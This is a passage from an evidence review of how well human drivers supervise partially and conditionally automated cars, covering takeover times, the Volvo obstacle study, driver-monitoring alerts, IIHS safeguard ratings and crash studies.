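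Suppose that takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, which is typical of the experiments in the review, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. By this rough calculation, about one driver in 140 would need more than seven seconds just to start steering or braking. The true share could easily be higher, because the experiments include few people who are asleep, drunk or ill.

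The review proposes setting the budget for each takeover separately:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time for everything after the driver first touches the wheel or pedal, such as finding a gap and changing lanes. Across the experiments that recommended a budget and reported takeover times, the averages were 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6.00 seconds for the buffer. A car travels about 270 metres in those 8.65 seconds at 70 mph, so it would have to detect that far ahead that it was about to need the driver's help.

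The six-second average buffer depends partly on which time budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 studies that the review lists, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. For example, Gold tested five and seven seconds and recommended at least seven, while Wu and colleagues tested budgets up to 15 seconds and recommended 15.

A budget can also be too long. If the car issues a takeover request well before the driver can see any reason for it, the driver may dismiss it as a false alarm. The review describes an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget grows and then get worse. It gives no figures for the curve, and the best budget varies with speed, traffic and what the driver was doing.

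A driver who misses the time budget won't necessarily crash. Pipkorn notes that under United Nations rules, a car whose driver doesn't respond to a takeover request must bring itself to a safe stop. Level 3 therefore depends much less on the slowest drivers than one would expect from the takeover times, provided the car can still stop safely in the situation that prompted the request.

#### Knowing what is going on and having capacity to spare

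Some drivers take over well and others badly when given the same amount of time. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They put 57 drivers in a simulator on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit. A takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get past. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task that occupied them until the request.

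The researchers used questionnaires and eye movements to estimate each driver's situational awareness and spare capacity, then tested how well each measure predicted performance in 466 takeovers. Situational awareness is how well a person perceives and understands their surroundings and can foresee what will happen next. Spare capacity is what the person is capable of minus what the situation demands, so a nervous driver in heavy traffic has little.

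Drivers with better situational awareness responded faster, especially in their first reflexive movements. Spare mental capacity mattered more for the quality of the takeover, as measured by drivers' own ratings and the car's path. If this is right, an alert that quickly gets a driver's attention will improve takeover time more than quality. To improve quality, a carmaker would have to make the task easier, for instance by slowing the car before handing over control.

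The results are correlations, and drivers filled in the questionnaires after each takeover. Drivers who had just swerved clumsily past a wreck might well have rated the situation as demanding because they had handled it badly. The eye-movement data are less open to this problem.

### When the car gives no warning

The best-known test of supervising drivers comes from the carmaker Volvo. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. The important results come from the 76 drivers who faced an obstacle that the car would not avoid by itself.

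*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. For half an hour, the car very reliably steered itself and followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h. Then the drivers came over a crest and could see an object in their lane about 11 seconds ahead, either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Three seconds later the lead car hid it again. When the object was about 60 metres away, the lead car suddenly swerved out of the lane, leaving the driver about three seconds to act. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

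The drivers had been told what their job was. Sixteen had read detailed instructions, and the other 60 had received classroom training on the system's limits, including its inability to detect objects in the lane. If they looked away too long or too often, the car displayed a reminder to watch the road. Strictly speaking, the car did not malfunction when it missed an object, since the researchers had declared this limitation beforehand, but for the driver it was a failure without warning.

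Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object, or 28 per cent, and they did so while looking at it.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Told to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Free to take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Object was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Object was a bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust in the car | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

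About the same share of drivers hit the car as ran over the bag, which suggests that they didn't run over the bag just because it was a bag. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help, which is a problem for European regulations that rely on such a rule. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that the rule might still help with other failures. For instance, if a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver already holding the wheel may resist by reflex.

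None of the 21 drivers who hit the object braked. Investigators' reconstructions show that drivers also failed to brake in some real crashes. About half of the 21 never began to steer, and a third had no hand on the wheel at impact. An average takeover time for this experiment would leave out the drivers who did worst.

#### Why they watched it happen

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the drivers saw the object but thought the car would deal with it. In interviews afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite instructions to the contrary. More than three-quarters had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late.

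Pipkorn and colleagues describe how this could work from moment to moment. An obstacle grows in the driver's view as the car approaches, and it grows faster the closer it gets. People driving by hand brake when it grows faster than they expect. Someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth before acting, because they would see the same thing just before the car slowed down. By the time they can tell that the car isn't going to brake, it may be too late.

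This problem differs from automation complacency, in which people watch too little. A camera tracking the driver's gaze would have detected no problem in the last two seconds before almost all of these crashes. But attention had mattered earlier, and 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Just before the object came into view, the drivers who crashed spent about 70 per cent of the time looking at the road ahead, compared with 86 per cent for those who did not.

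Trust and crashing may be less strongly linked than they appear, because the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a stationary car has a reason to say that they trusted the automation. High trust also does not explain the crashes on its own, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

#### What the 28 per cent measures

The result is a miss rate for a single kind of failure. Because the sample was only 76 drivers, the true rate among similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent.

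The task was harder than usual in some ways, because the lead car hid the object until the last three seconds and the test car lacked the emergency braking that many real cars would apply. It was easier in other ways, because the drivers had better training than almost any car buyer gets, had used the automation for only half an hour, and knew they were in an experiment.

The same result also supports supervision. Without a driver, the car would have hit the object all 76 times, and the drivers prevented 55 of those crashes. Anyone who cites the study to argue that people are hopeless supervisors has to explain why removing them would be an improvement. It would be if the car could detect the object itself, but that would require a better car than the one tested.

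The experiment had no group of people driving by hand, so it can't show how many of the 21 would have crashed anyway. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compares supervising with driving by hand in a simulator. When hazards developed ahead, people supervising a hands-off car made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people driving by hand, and came closer in time to a collision. Most of those driving by hand acted before they were forced to. People would therefore act later as supervisors than their driving records suggest, at least in situations like these.

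### Earlier warnings

Pipkorn later repeated the Volvo event with a car that drivers did not have to supervise. The car issued a takeover request before the object appeared, and nobody crashed.

Drivers who had been free to ignore the road did better than drivers who had been told to watch it, probably because they knew they had to avoid the object themselves. They had switched off the automation and were driving by the time they met the object, so they had no reason to wait and see what the car would do. Everyone in the automated-driving experiments, both on the test track and in traffic, responded to the requests. Pipkorn did not find the severe delays that simulator studies had reported after automated driving, and thinks the test environment and the assumed abilities of the car may both explain the difference.

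For up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, even once they had control, drivers looked at the road less than people driving manually do, partly because they were looking at the instruments. At 70 mph, a car travels about 470 metres in that time. A driver can therefore take over quickly and still miss something for several seconds afterwards.

This is good evidence for the Level 3 arrangement, in which the person rests until the car requests a takeover, but it offers little support for relying on a supervising driver. A car can give an early warning only if it detects the problem in advance. It may identify upcoming roadworks or the end of a motorway, but it can't warn the driver about a stationary lorry it fails to detect. In such cases, only a second system that detects what the first one missed could request a takeover, and that system could usually apply the brakes as well.

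Practice has a similar limitation. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over one second faster the second time than the first, which is among the largest effects it reports. On-road studies have also found that people get faster over several rides. The owner of a Level 3 car would get this practice in normal driving, since the car would hand back control whenever it left its permitted conditions. Owners of Level 2 cars also take control often, but mostly in harmless situations, and they may never practise stopping for an obstacle that the car has not responded to.

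### Experts who keep watching anyway

Some people supervise well even when they don't have to. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) recruited eight senior Dutch driving assessors, whose work includes training new examiners. Each sat in the back of a modified Renault, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A professional driver hidden in front imitated a Level 3 car in real traffic jams. The assessors could take their eyes off the road whenever the system was on. The researchers asked them to think aloud.

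Almost all the assessors kept watching. They checked their mirrors, tried to work out the reason for takeover requests, and often took control before a request came. One said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work." Another assessor, however, briefly looked at his phone. The researchers conclude that the assessors treated a Level 3 car as if it were Level 2.

Supporters of human supervision can reasonably take this as a sign that the failures in other experiments are not inevitable. Training, habit and a professional interest in other people's mistakes seem to keep some people attentive. A company that employs safety operators could select and train them for these qualities.

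The study is much weaker evidence about ordinary owners. One assessor said he was alert because of the job, and another thought that most drivers would check their mirrors less. The assessors also had to talk about the traffic, which makes it hard to look away. The sessions included 84 separate takeover situations in under ten hours, about one every seven minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that with interruptions this frequent, staying alert may take less effort than repeatedly relaxing and refocusing. A driver whose car rarely needs help would not have that reason to stay alert. The study also didn't stage a dangerous silent failure, so it shows that experts look at the road but not that they would notice such a failure.

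The assessors pressed buttons to take control 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving large gaps or holding up other traffic. Musk's argument against supervisors depends on how often unrequested interventions cause crashes. This study couldn't measure that, because the hidden driver actually kept control. Most takeover experiments can't measure it either, because they stage situations in which the person does need to act.

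### What failures do to trust

In the Volvo experiment the drivers who trusted the car least did best, so it matters how trust changes when the automation fails. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, using a simulator at the University of California, Los Angeles. They analysed data from 50 participants aged 19 to 39. Each took four drives of about five minutes in which the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. On two drives, when the cars were less than five seconds from colliding, a message told the driver to brake. The other two drives had no message.

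Trust fell sharply. Before the drives, 74 per cent of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28 per cent did. Fewer were also willing afterwards to hand over the driving when tired or bored. Failures without a warning lowered trust more. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust at about 4.7 after a drive with a warning and 3.9 after one without.

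Despite its title, the paper does not report whether people who trusted the car less took over any better. The researchers recorded reaction times and crashes but left those results for later work. If lower trust makes people act sooner, as the Volvo results suggest it might, staging a few failures in a simulator could be a useful part of training. Nobody has yet shown how long the effect would last once the driver was back in a car that almost never fails.

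A car that usually warns its driver makes most failures easier to handle, but the results also raise the possibility that the driver will still trust the car when it fails without warning. In the version of the Volvo event with a takeover request, drivers knew they were in control before the danger arrived. A car that doesn't always warn them could leave drivers less sure whether they are in control.

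### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all the experiments Zhang and colleagues pooled used simulators, and only five used a real car. People may feel less need to hurry in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, and the evidence suggests that they do respond faster in real cars. The review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging only 1.14 seconds. Many of those drivers were presumably professionals testing the cars, so an ordinary owner might not match them. But Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which people responded faster than in a simulator.

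These experiments probably measure people at their readiest, because staged emergencies come far more often than real ones. In the experiment on situational awareness and spare capacity, each person had nine takeovers in one session, and every takeover came within 30 to 60 seconds of the automation starting. People had little time to get bored or lose track of the traffic, and after the first few takeovers they knew what to expect. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request.

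The Volvo experiment came closer to ordinary supervision by staging its obstacle after half an hour of uneventful driving, but that is still very short compared with months of commuting in the same car. People who have watched a car handle thousands of stationary vehicles have much more reason to expect it to handle the next one. If the Volvo drivers failed to act because they expected the car to respond, long experience could make the problem worse.

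Volunteers also tend to expect a test, so the Volvo researchers concealed the purpose of the drive and asked participants not to tell their colleagues about it. Even so, every driver had a test leader and a safety driver sitting behind them, on a closed track with only one other moving car. These conditions gave the drivers strong reason to expect that something would go wrong, but more than a quarter still drove into the obstacle.

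## What drivers do when they supervise real cars

Researchers lend drivers cars fitted with cameras and record their hand and eye movements while they supervise the automation over weeks of ordinary commuting, rather than for half an hour on a test track. In several of these studies, people ate, groomed themselves and handled their phones more with the automation on, at least once they were used to it. But the recordings are short, and one American study found signs that drivers concentrate harder when they supervise.

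### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronic devices or take both hands off the wheel.

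According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. IIHS first reported that they were more than twice as likely, but raised the figure after finding errors in how analysts had coded the video.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed data from those ten drivers and added 19 more. Volvo's dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automated steering on more continuously. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent.

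Analysts watched video of each driver on motorways and similar roads. They counted drivers as distracted when they were handling a phone or the car's controls and screen, eating, drinking, grooming, reading, or reaching for something.

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted by hand, weeks 1–2 | Distracted by hand, weeks 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
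|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 2.6 | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 3.0 | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 25.9 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

For the first two weeks, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but after that they were more distracted with it. From the beginning, Group C was distracted about a third of the time.

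The results for the first two groups are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes. They were distracted for 24.7 per cent of that time, or about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on activities such as eating and grooming, so one or two long meals could account for the figure. In group A, the odds of having both hands off the wheel in those weeks were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, but that estimate is based on about four minutes of hands-off driving. The tripling of group A's distraction could also be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a slight fall to an elevenfold rise.

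Group C supplied much more data. In its first two weeks, the odds of distraction were 2.25 times as high when drivers used Pilot Assist as when they drove by hand. In the last two weeks, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant, partly because the drivers had become more distracted when driving by hand too.

The reason group C relaxed so quickly is unclear. Reagan and colleagues had changed the recruitment rules to get people who drove more on highways, and changed the training to emphasise the benefits of the automation. Either change, or the smoother software, might have made the drivers bolder.

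### Signs that drivers concentrate harder

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded largely by North American motoring clubs, paid for a study with a different result. For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave each of 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation a Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo or Nissan that had it. The participants commuted in the car for six to eight weeks. Before and after those weeks, they drove two interstate highways near Salt Lake City, with and without the automation, while a researcher rode along.

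During these test drives, a device taped to the driver's forearm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button against the steering wheel. People respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention. Response times averaged 354 milliseconds in a parked car and 450 on the road.

| Road | Test drive | By hand | With automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
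| Straight, busy I-15 | Before the weeks of commuting | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| Straight, busy I-15 | After | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Winding, mountainous I-80 | Before | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| Winding, mountainous I-80 | After | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Drivers responded to the buzzes more slowly with the automation on in every condition, and missed slightly more of them. Strayer and colleagues conclude that supervising the automation raised drivers' workload, and that drivers may have paid more attention to the road than when driving by hand. On the straight road, though, the difference shrank by more than half after weeks of practice, as one would expect if drivers were becoming complacent.

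The buzzer test measures how much attention a driver has left over, but not what is using the rest. A driver who responds slowly might be watching the traffic closely or trying to understand the car's display. The researchers also placed electrodes on drivers' scalps, hoping to measure mental effort and visual engagement more directly, but found no difference between supervising and driving by hand.

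The commuting part of the study raises a more serious problem for the Volvo results. On one random day each week, participants had to leave the automation off. They texted more with the automation on than when they chose to drive by hand. But between automated driving and the days when they had no choice, there was no significant difference in texting, only more listening to the radio with the automation on.

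The likely reason is that people switch the automation on when the driving is easy, which is also when they feel safe picking up a phone. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) reports that drivers used the automation less when conditions were demanding. The Volvo trial had no days when drivers were required to drive manually, so easy traffic may explain some of the distraction it recorded under Pilot Assist.

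Even so, the AAA drivers relaxed in some ways. As the weeks passed, their cars issued more warnings for lax supervision, and the drivers told the researchers they were increasingly comfortable driving without monitoring the automation closely. They also did more tasks unrelated to driving, but this happened whether or not the automation was on, so they may just have been getting comfortable in a borrowed car.

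Differences in test conditions help reconcile the two studies. In the AAA workload tests, drivers had a researcher in the car, and had taken a breathalyser test and slept for at least six hours beforehand. In an earlier workload study, Strayer and colleagues did not let drivers use their phones. Parasuraman's laboratory participants also monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do. The Volvo drivers were mostly alone and had their phones and breakfast with them, so they could use the attention that the automation freed for something else.

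Experience also affects how closely drivers supervise. Drivers in groups A and B showed little distraction during their first two weeks, which fits the extra effort in the first AAA test drive. Strayer and colleagues cite other on-road studies that found no effect of partial automation on heart rate or mind wandering, but those drivers were also new to the technology. Beginners probably watch an unfamiliar system closely and then relax, some within days and others over weeks.

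### Drivers' own reasons

For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (2026), Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about the assistance features in their cars. The drivers described losing skills, taking more risks, paying less attention, and coming to depend on warnings or ignore them.

One driver stopped at traffic lights with adaptive cruise control on and could not remember how the car had come to a halt. It had been following another vehicle, which had stopped. On another occasion, with no vehicle in front, the same driver wondered why the car wasn't slowing for a red light and had to brake hard. The system stops only for a vehicle ahead.

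The same driver switched the system on when tired, reasoning that "it will probably react a bit faster than I will". That may well be true, and if the person was going to drive anyway, the system could make the trip safer. But it could also encourage tired people to set out or keep driving when they would otherwise have stayed at home or stopped for a rest.

Some adaptations were good. One driver kept a longer distance from the car in front to avoid setting off the collision warning. But more people described changes for the worse, including one who took both hands off the wheel until the car beeped about a kilometre later.

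The interviews are weak evidence of how common this behaviour is. Some interviewees described their spouses rather than themselves, some rarely used the features, and much of the discussion was about parking cameras and simple cruise control rather than Level 2 systems. The interviews are better evidence that drivers often have a reason for relaxing, and that the reason can rest on a wrong idea of what the car can do. A Department for Transport review likewise found that drivers frequently overestimated how well Level 2 systems cope with bad weather and complex traffic.

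### Distraction as a substitute for crashes

On-road studies measure distraction because they cannot record enough crashes. In one of the larger studies, NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 120 people borrowed instrumented cars for four weeks each. If each person drove 1,000 miles, we would expect two or three crashes in total, most of them trivial, based on Goodall's average of about 20 crashes per million miles. The Volvo analysis covered about 8,600 miles, and an average driver would probably not crash in that distance.

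Distraction is a reasonable substitute for crash risk when people drive by hand, because researchers have repeatedly linked handling a phone and looking away from the road to crashes. It is a less certain substitute with automation. A working system keeps the car in its lane and away from the vehicle in front, so a glance at a phone should be less dangerous than in manual driving. But if the system fails during the glance, nobody is controlling the car properly. Reagan and colleagues accept that a distracting task should be safer with automation, other things being equal, but note that nobody has yet demonstrated this.

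The Volvo measure is also broad. It counts a driver who sips coffee while watching the road as distracted, but not one who stares ahead and daydreams. Distraction very probably raises the miss rate, *m*, because people can't respond to what they haven't noticed, but these studies can't show by how much.

### How a car checks that someone is watching

Carmakers try to limit distraction with driver monitoring systems, which use sensors in the steering wheel, a camera in the cabin, or both. Some wheel sensors detect touch. Others detect turning force, so they may miss a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it. A cabin camera tracks the driver's head or eyes to estimate whether the driver is looking at the road.

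None of this equipment detects attention directly. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message. A camera would detect that, but it would not have detected the inattention of the drivers on Volvo's test track who hit an obstacle they were looking at. Cameras can also miss drivers who aren't looking at the road, and Ford's monitoring failed in two fatal crashes.

When the system detects no sign of attention, it issues a series of increasingly insistent alerts. In the Tesla Model 3 that researchers at IIHS and MIT studied, the alerts had four stages:

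1. A small grey picture of hands on a wheel appears on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. There is no sound.
2. The hands turn red, the light flashes faster and the car emits a short tone.
3. The car emits two short tones.
4. A large red warning appears with a continuous tone. The car slows down, and the driver cannot use the automated steering again for the rest of the trip. This is called a lockout.

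The silent first stage could last about 15 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, the car would travel about 435 metres in that time, and a driver looking down at a phone might not see the screen. Carmakers start gently because a sudden loud alarm could annoy drivers or startle them into swerving.

### Fourteen people learn Autopilot's timing

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these alerts during a month with the car. Tesla's Autopilot did not yet use the car's cabin camera to monitor drivers, so it relied on the turning force they applied to the wheel.

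The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. Nearly all ended at the first, silent stage.

| Week | Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers set off more reminders as the month went on, but let fewer of them escalate. They also ended first-stage reminders about 0.4 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1. However, drivers who had their hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to touch it in both weeks.

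Their behavior after a reminder changed more. By week 4, those who took their hands off again did so about a second sooner than in week 1. In the period from ten seconds before a first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Looking away from both the road and the screen rose by nine points, and so did activities unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the alerts became unpleasant.

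David Harkey, the president of IIHS, attributed drivers' behavior to training. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), he warns that people who are taught that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

The results can also be read more favourably. Long lapses became rarer, and a driver who looks away for five seconds at a time is probably safer than one who looks away for 20. The reminders clearly influenced people, and a system that measured attention better might push them towards better habits. But short lapses might also become so frequent that the driver never properly catches up with the traffic in between. The study can't show which reading is right, because the researchers analysed behaviour only around the reminders and nobody drove without them for comparison.

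The wheel sensor also trained drivers badly by warning them when they already had a hand on the wheel. The driver had a hand there in about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video, and in eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed the driver's hands. Drivers who are warned while doing roughly what the manual tells them to do have good reason to see the warning as a nuisance to switch off. In 3 per cent of the reminders, drivers moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

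One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. That person responded faster over the weeks, which suggests that losing the system for the rest of a trip can discourage even a persistent offender. But three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within about two seconds. They may not have noticed or understood the message. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the alerts earlier, escalating them faster, and adjusting them to each driver's record.

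### Keeping drivers involved

Driver monitoring reacts after a driver has stopped paying attention. Some systems instead give the driver something to do through cooperative steering, which lets a person steer a little without switching the automation off. If every small correction turns the system off, drivers have a reason not to steer.

Volvo's updates allowed more steering of this kind. In the last two weeks of the trial, group A's drivers kept both hands off the wheel for an average of 11 seconds at a time, compared with about four seconds for group C, who drove the updated cars. Volvo's representatives thought this difference fitted the purpose of the updates. The more urgent warnings may also have helped. But group C was also the most distracted group, and its drivers still used their phones.

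A car could also ask the driver questions. *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (Shipman, 2025) describes two simulator experiments by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University, each with 24 people. The car beeped and displayed a question, such as whether the speed limit was still 55 miles an hour. In the first experiment, people who answered questions about the driving were best at taking over from the car. Even a question about whether they had eaten breakfast helped, probably because it relieved the boredom.

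In the second experiment, the researchers paid people to solve anagrams on their phones while supervising the car. Everyone was worse at taking over, and the questions made almost no difference. Such questions seem to help a driver who has too little to do, but not one who is absorbed in something else. An owner who hears the same questions on every commute may start answering them without looking, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

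### What ratings and regulations require

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Its core principle is that a system should ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. IIHS gives a car a good rating only if it monitors both gaze and hand position and uses several kinds of escalating alert. IIHS also checks what the car does if the driver never responds, and whether the automation will run when the driver has unfastened the seat belt or turned off emergency braking.

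None of the first 14 partial driving automation systems that IIHS rated had good safeguards. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) identifies the acceptable system as Lexus's and the marginal ones as General Motors' and Nissan's. Ford's BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems were rated poor.

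The ratings measure a car's design, not whether its drivers pay attention or crash less. They also go out of date quickly. Automotive Fleet reported that some manufacturers were already changing their systems through software updates, and that the tested Tesla software predated the company's December 2023 recall. Harkey was optimistic because at least one system did well in each category, which suggests that the fixes already exist.

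Europe has both ratings and binding rules for driver assistance systems. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars for European buyers, has rated these systems since 2020 on how well they control the car and keep the driver engaged. UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed for long periods while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to escalate its warnings if the driver doesn't respond. The car must also monitor both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking, so a wheel sensor like the one in the Tesla study would not be enough.

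At least one company has moved towards looser monitoring. In December 2025, Musk told an owner on X that Tesla's latest software would allow texting at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most American states ban texting while driving, and the person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car is still the driver.

The best argument for a lenient monitor is that a strict one may lead people to switch the automation off so they can text, which is worse than texting with it on. In the Volvo recordings, people handled phones or the car's controls and screen for 3 to 9 per cent of the time they were driving by hand, which gives this argument some support. But allowing texting would probably also make people text more. A driver reading a message is unlikely to catch a mistake the car makes, even if the traffic looked good when the message arrived.

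## Crash records of cars that a driver supervises

A car with a distracted supervisor may still crash less often than a car driven without automation, because the automation prevents some crashes. Crash records should show whether it prevents more crashes than the distraction causes. IIHS studies of Nissans and BMWs found no convincing evidence that partial automation changed how often they crashed. Tesla reports about half as many serious collisions with its automation on as when people drive its cars by hand on the same kinds of road, but it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the automation.

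### Nissans and BMWs on American freeways

Cars with partial automation usually also have simpler safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) tried to find out what partial automation adds to these. She studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some of which had Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, some of which had BMW's Driving Assistant Plus.

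Cicchino collected police crash reports from 17 states for the years 2013 to 2022. She kept only the two kinds of crash that these systems might prevent, which were running into the vehicle ahead and drifting out of the lane. The manufacturers identified which cars had which equipment, and odometer readings gave an estimate of how far the cars had travelled. She then fitted a regression of this form:

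ln(expected crashes) = ln(miles) + *a* + *b* × *S* + adjustments

*S* is 1 for cars with the system and 0 for cars without it. The adjustments cover state, model year, and the driver's age and gender. *e*ᵇ is the crash rate of cars with the system divided by the rate of otherwise similar cars without it. A ratio of 0.75 means 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile.

The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the simpler safety feature for the same kind of crash. Brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

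| Cars and type of crash | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower (0 to 45%) | 43% lower (20 to 59%) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% lower (0 to 44%) | 31% lower (7 to 49%) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

Cars with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist crashed less on freeways than cars without it, but the difference was even larger on slow local roads. Drivers seldom use such systems there, and below about 37 mph ProPILOT Assist keeps the car centred in its lane only when it is following another vehicle. If the automation were preventing the crashes, the difference should have nearly disappeared on slow roads. This suggests that something else about these cars or their owners accounts for much of it.

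Better headlights may explain some of the difference between Rogues with and without ProPILOT Assist. IIHS (2024) explains that Rogues of that age had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and that cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. Rogues with the system had 43 per cent fewer lane departures on freeways in the dark than those with only lane departure prevention. But better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 per cent, so they can't explain the whole difference. They should matter even less in rear-end crashes, because the vehicle ahead has tail lights. The people who paid extra for the system may also have been more careful drivers.

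Nissan's ProPILOT Assist may have a larger benefit on freeways than the table shows, because Cicchino knew each car's total mileage but not its freeway mileage. If owners with the system did more of their driving on freeways, that alone would reduce their crashes on slow roads and make the system's freeway benefit look smaller than it is.

The police reports also did not record whether the system was on. Cicchino cites an earlier trial in which drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for only 8 to 20 per cent of their freeway miles on average. If a system halves the crash rate while it is on, and people use it for a fifth of their freeway miles, the car's freeway crash rate falls by only 10 per cent. The BMW study could easily have missed a benefit of that size, or an equally large harm. The same arithmetic casts more doubt on the Nissan result, because at that level of use even a system that prevented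 every crash while it was on would lower the rate by only 20 per cent, less than the 26 per cent in the table.

### Insurance claims and Super Cruise

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, had studied the same models in 2021 using insurance claims. Rogues with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction.

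BMWs and Minis with the braking and warning features had 13 per cent fewer such claims. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer, and those with Driving Assistant Plus showed no further reduction. The 25 per cent reduction may not be due to cruise control. Cicchino found that BMWs with cruise control also had a better version of emergency braking, which on some models worked at any speed rather than only up to 35 mph.

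The insurance studies could not separate freeway crashes from those in car parks, so minor car-park bumps may have hidden a reduction in high-speed crashes. A 2022 study of General Motors cars avoided this problem by comparing rear-end and lane-departure crashes on freeways, as Cicchino later did. By her account, it found no meaningful difference between cars with and without Super Cruise. Low use may have affected this result too, since data from GM owners show that Super Cruise was never used in 28 per cent of the cars equipped with it.

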